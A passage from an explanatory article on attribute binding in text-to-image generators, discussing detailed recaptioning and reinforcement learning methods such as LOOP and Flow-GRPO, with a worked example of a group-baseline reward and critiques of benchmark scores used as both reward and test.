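This should help with binding because a generator learns by predicting the noise in a picture from its caption. If the caption for our cube and sphere is "a red cube next to a blue sphere on a wooden desk", a model can predict the noise better by connecting the colours with the right objects, which wouldn't help if the caption were "toys on my desk". A benefit from more detailed captions would also fit the results of Gurung and colleagues and of Jeong and colleagues, whose small models learned to bind when the training input described both objects.

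The contribution of recaptioning to the improvement in finished generators is harder to measure, because developers usually changed the captions, the text encoder, the denoiser and the amount of data at about the same time. A direct test would train the same denoiser twice on the same pictures, once with short captions and once with detailed ones, and count the swapped colours in each version's output.

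Recaptioning has side effects. A captioning model can confuse objects too, and a generator trained on its mistakes would learn the wrong pairings. Models trained on long captions can also do worse on short prompts, as FLUX.1-dev did in the GenEval 2 study. Users may therefore need a second model to rewrite their prompts, which adds some time and can introduce details they didn't want.

### Rewarding correct images

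Reinforcement learning trains a generator on its own images. The generator produces several images for a prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the steps that led to the higher-rated images more likely.

Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a doctoral thesis, applies this to Stable Diffusion 2 with T2I-CompBench's scores as the reward. The method, called LOOP, draws $K$ images per prompt and maximises

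$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \text{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,(r_i - b_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of image $i$, and $b_i$ is the average score of the other images for the same prompt. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the likelihood of denoising step $t$ under the updated model with its likelihood under the model that generated the image. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive for large changes in one update.

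Suppose four images of a red cube and a blue sphere score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Each image's baseline $b_i$ is the average score of the other three, which is 0.37 for the best image and 0.6 for the worst. The values of $r_i - b_i$ are therefore 0.53, 0, −0.13 and −0.4. Training makes the steps that produced the first image more likely and the steps that produced the last two less likely. Images are compared only with others for the same prompt, so these values aren't higher just because a prompt is easy.

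In Gupta's published examples, LOOP includes every requested attribute where the original model and a standard reinforcement learning method each miss at least one. But T2I-CompBench supplies both the reward and the test, so a higher score could mean that the model binds attributes better or that it has learned to produce images that score well on this benchmark. The scorer is also a questionable training signal for binding, because training doesn't penalize attribute swaps that the scorer fails to detect.

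*Flow-GRPO* (2025) raises the same doubt about GenEval. It applies a similar comparison within groups of images to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and include Stable Diffusion 3.5. These models normally follow a fixed path from noise to image, so the method adds randomness to the steps to give the model alternatives to learn from. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Flow-GRPO reaches 0.95 on GenEval after 5,600 training steps, and a later variant, TempFlow-GRPO, reaches 0.97 after 3,800.

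These scores are suspiciously high, because GenEval's scorer wrongly rejects many images from recent generators. A generator that scores 95 to 97% has probably learned to draw objects in a way the scorer recognises, as well as to follow prompts more accurately. Drawing plain, well-separated objects on simple backgrounds would help with both.

The average doesn't isolate binding either. If GenEval's six categories count equally, a model with 0.95 overall could still fail up to 30% of the two-colour prompts if it got everything else right. Testing whether the training improved binding would require counting swapped colours on new prompts, with human judges or a scorer not used in the training. The survey also lists *Flow-GRPO*'s results for rendering text and for PickScore, a model of human preference, but *Flow-GRPO* treats these as separate training tasks, so they don't show whether binding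 improved.

Hong and colleagues point out that this kind of reward training changes the denoiser but leaves the text encoder fixed. If the gains do reflect better binding, the denoiser must have been making poor use of embeddings that were already good enough.

Reward training can worsen qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as variety or realism. To limit this, researchers commonly penalize the model for drifting too far from the original. Gupta omits the penalty, citing earlier evidence that it makes no difference to final performance. But that evidence is reassuring only if the performance measure covers the qualities that training might worsen.

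The training takes a lot of computation because the generator must draw many images, and standard methods discard each batch after one use. Gupta notes that the usual setup also keeps three models in memory: the original generator, the one being trained and the scorer. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores and reuses the best attempts, and reports matching or beating *Flow-GRPO* with about a third of the training steps on average. The trained generator runs as fast as the original, so a developer who serves millions of images can spend less on training than on steering each one.
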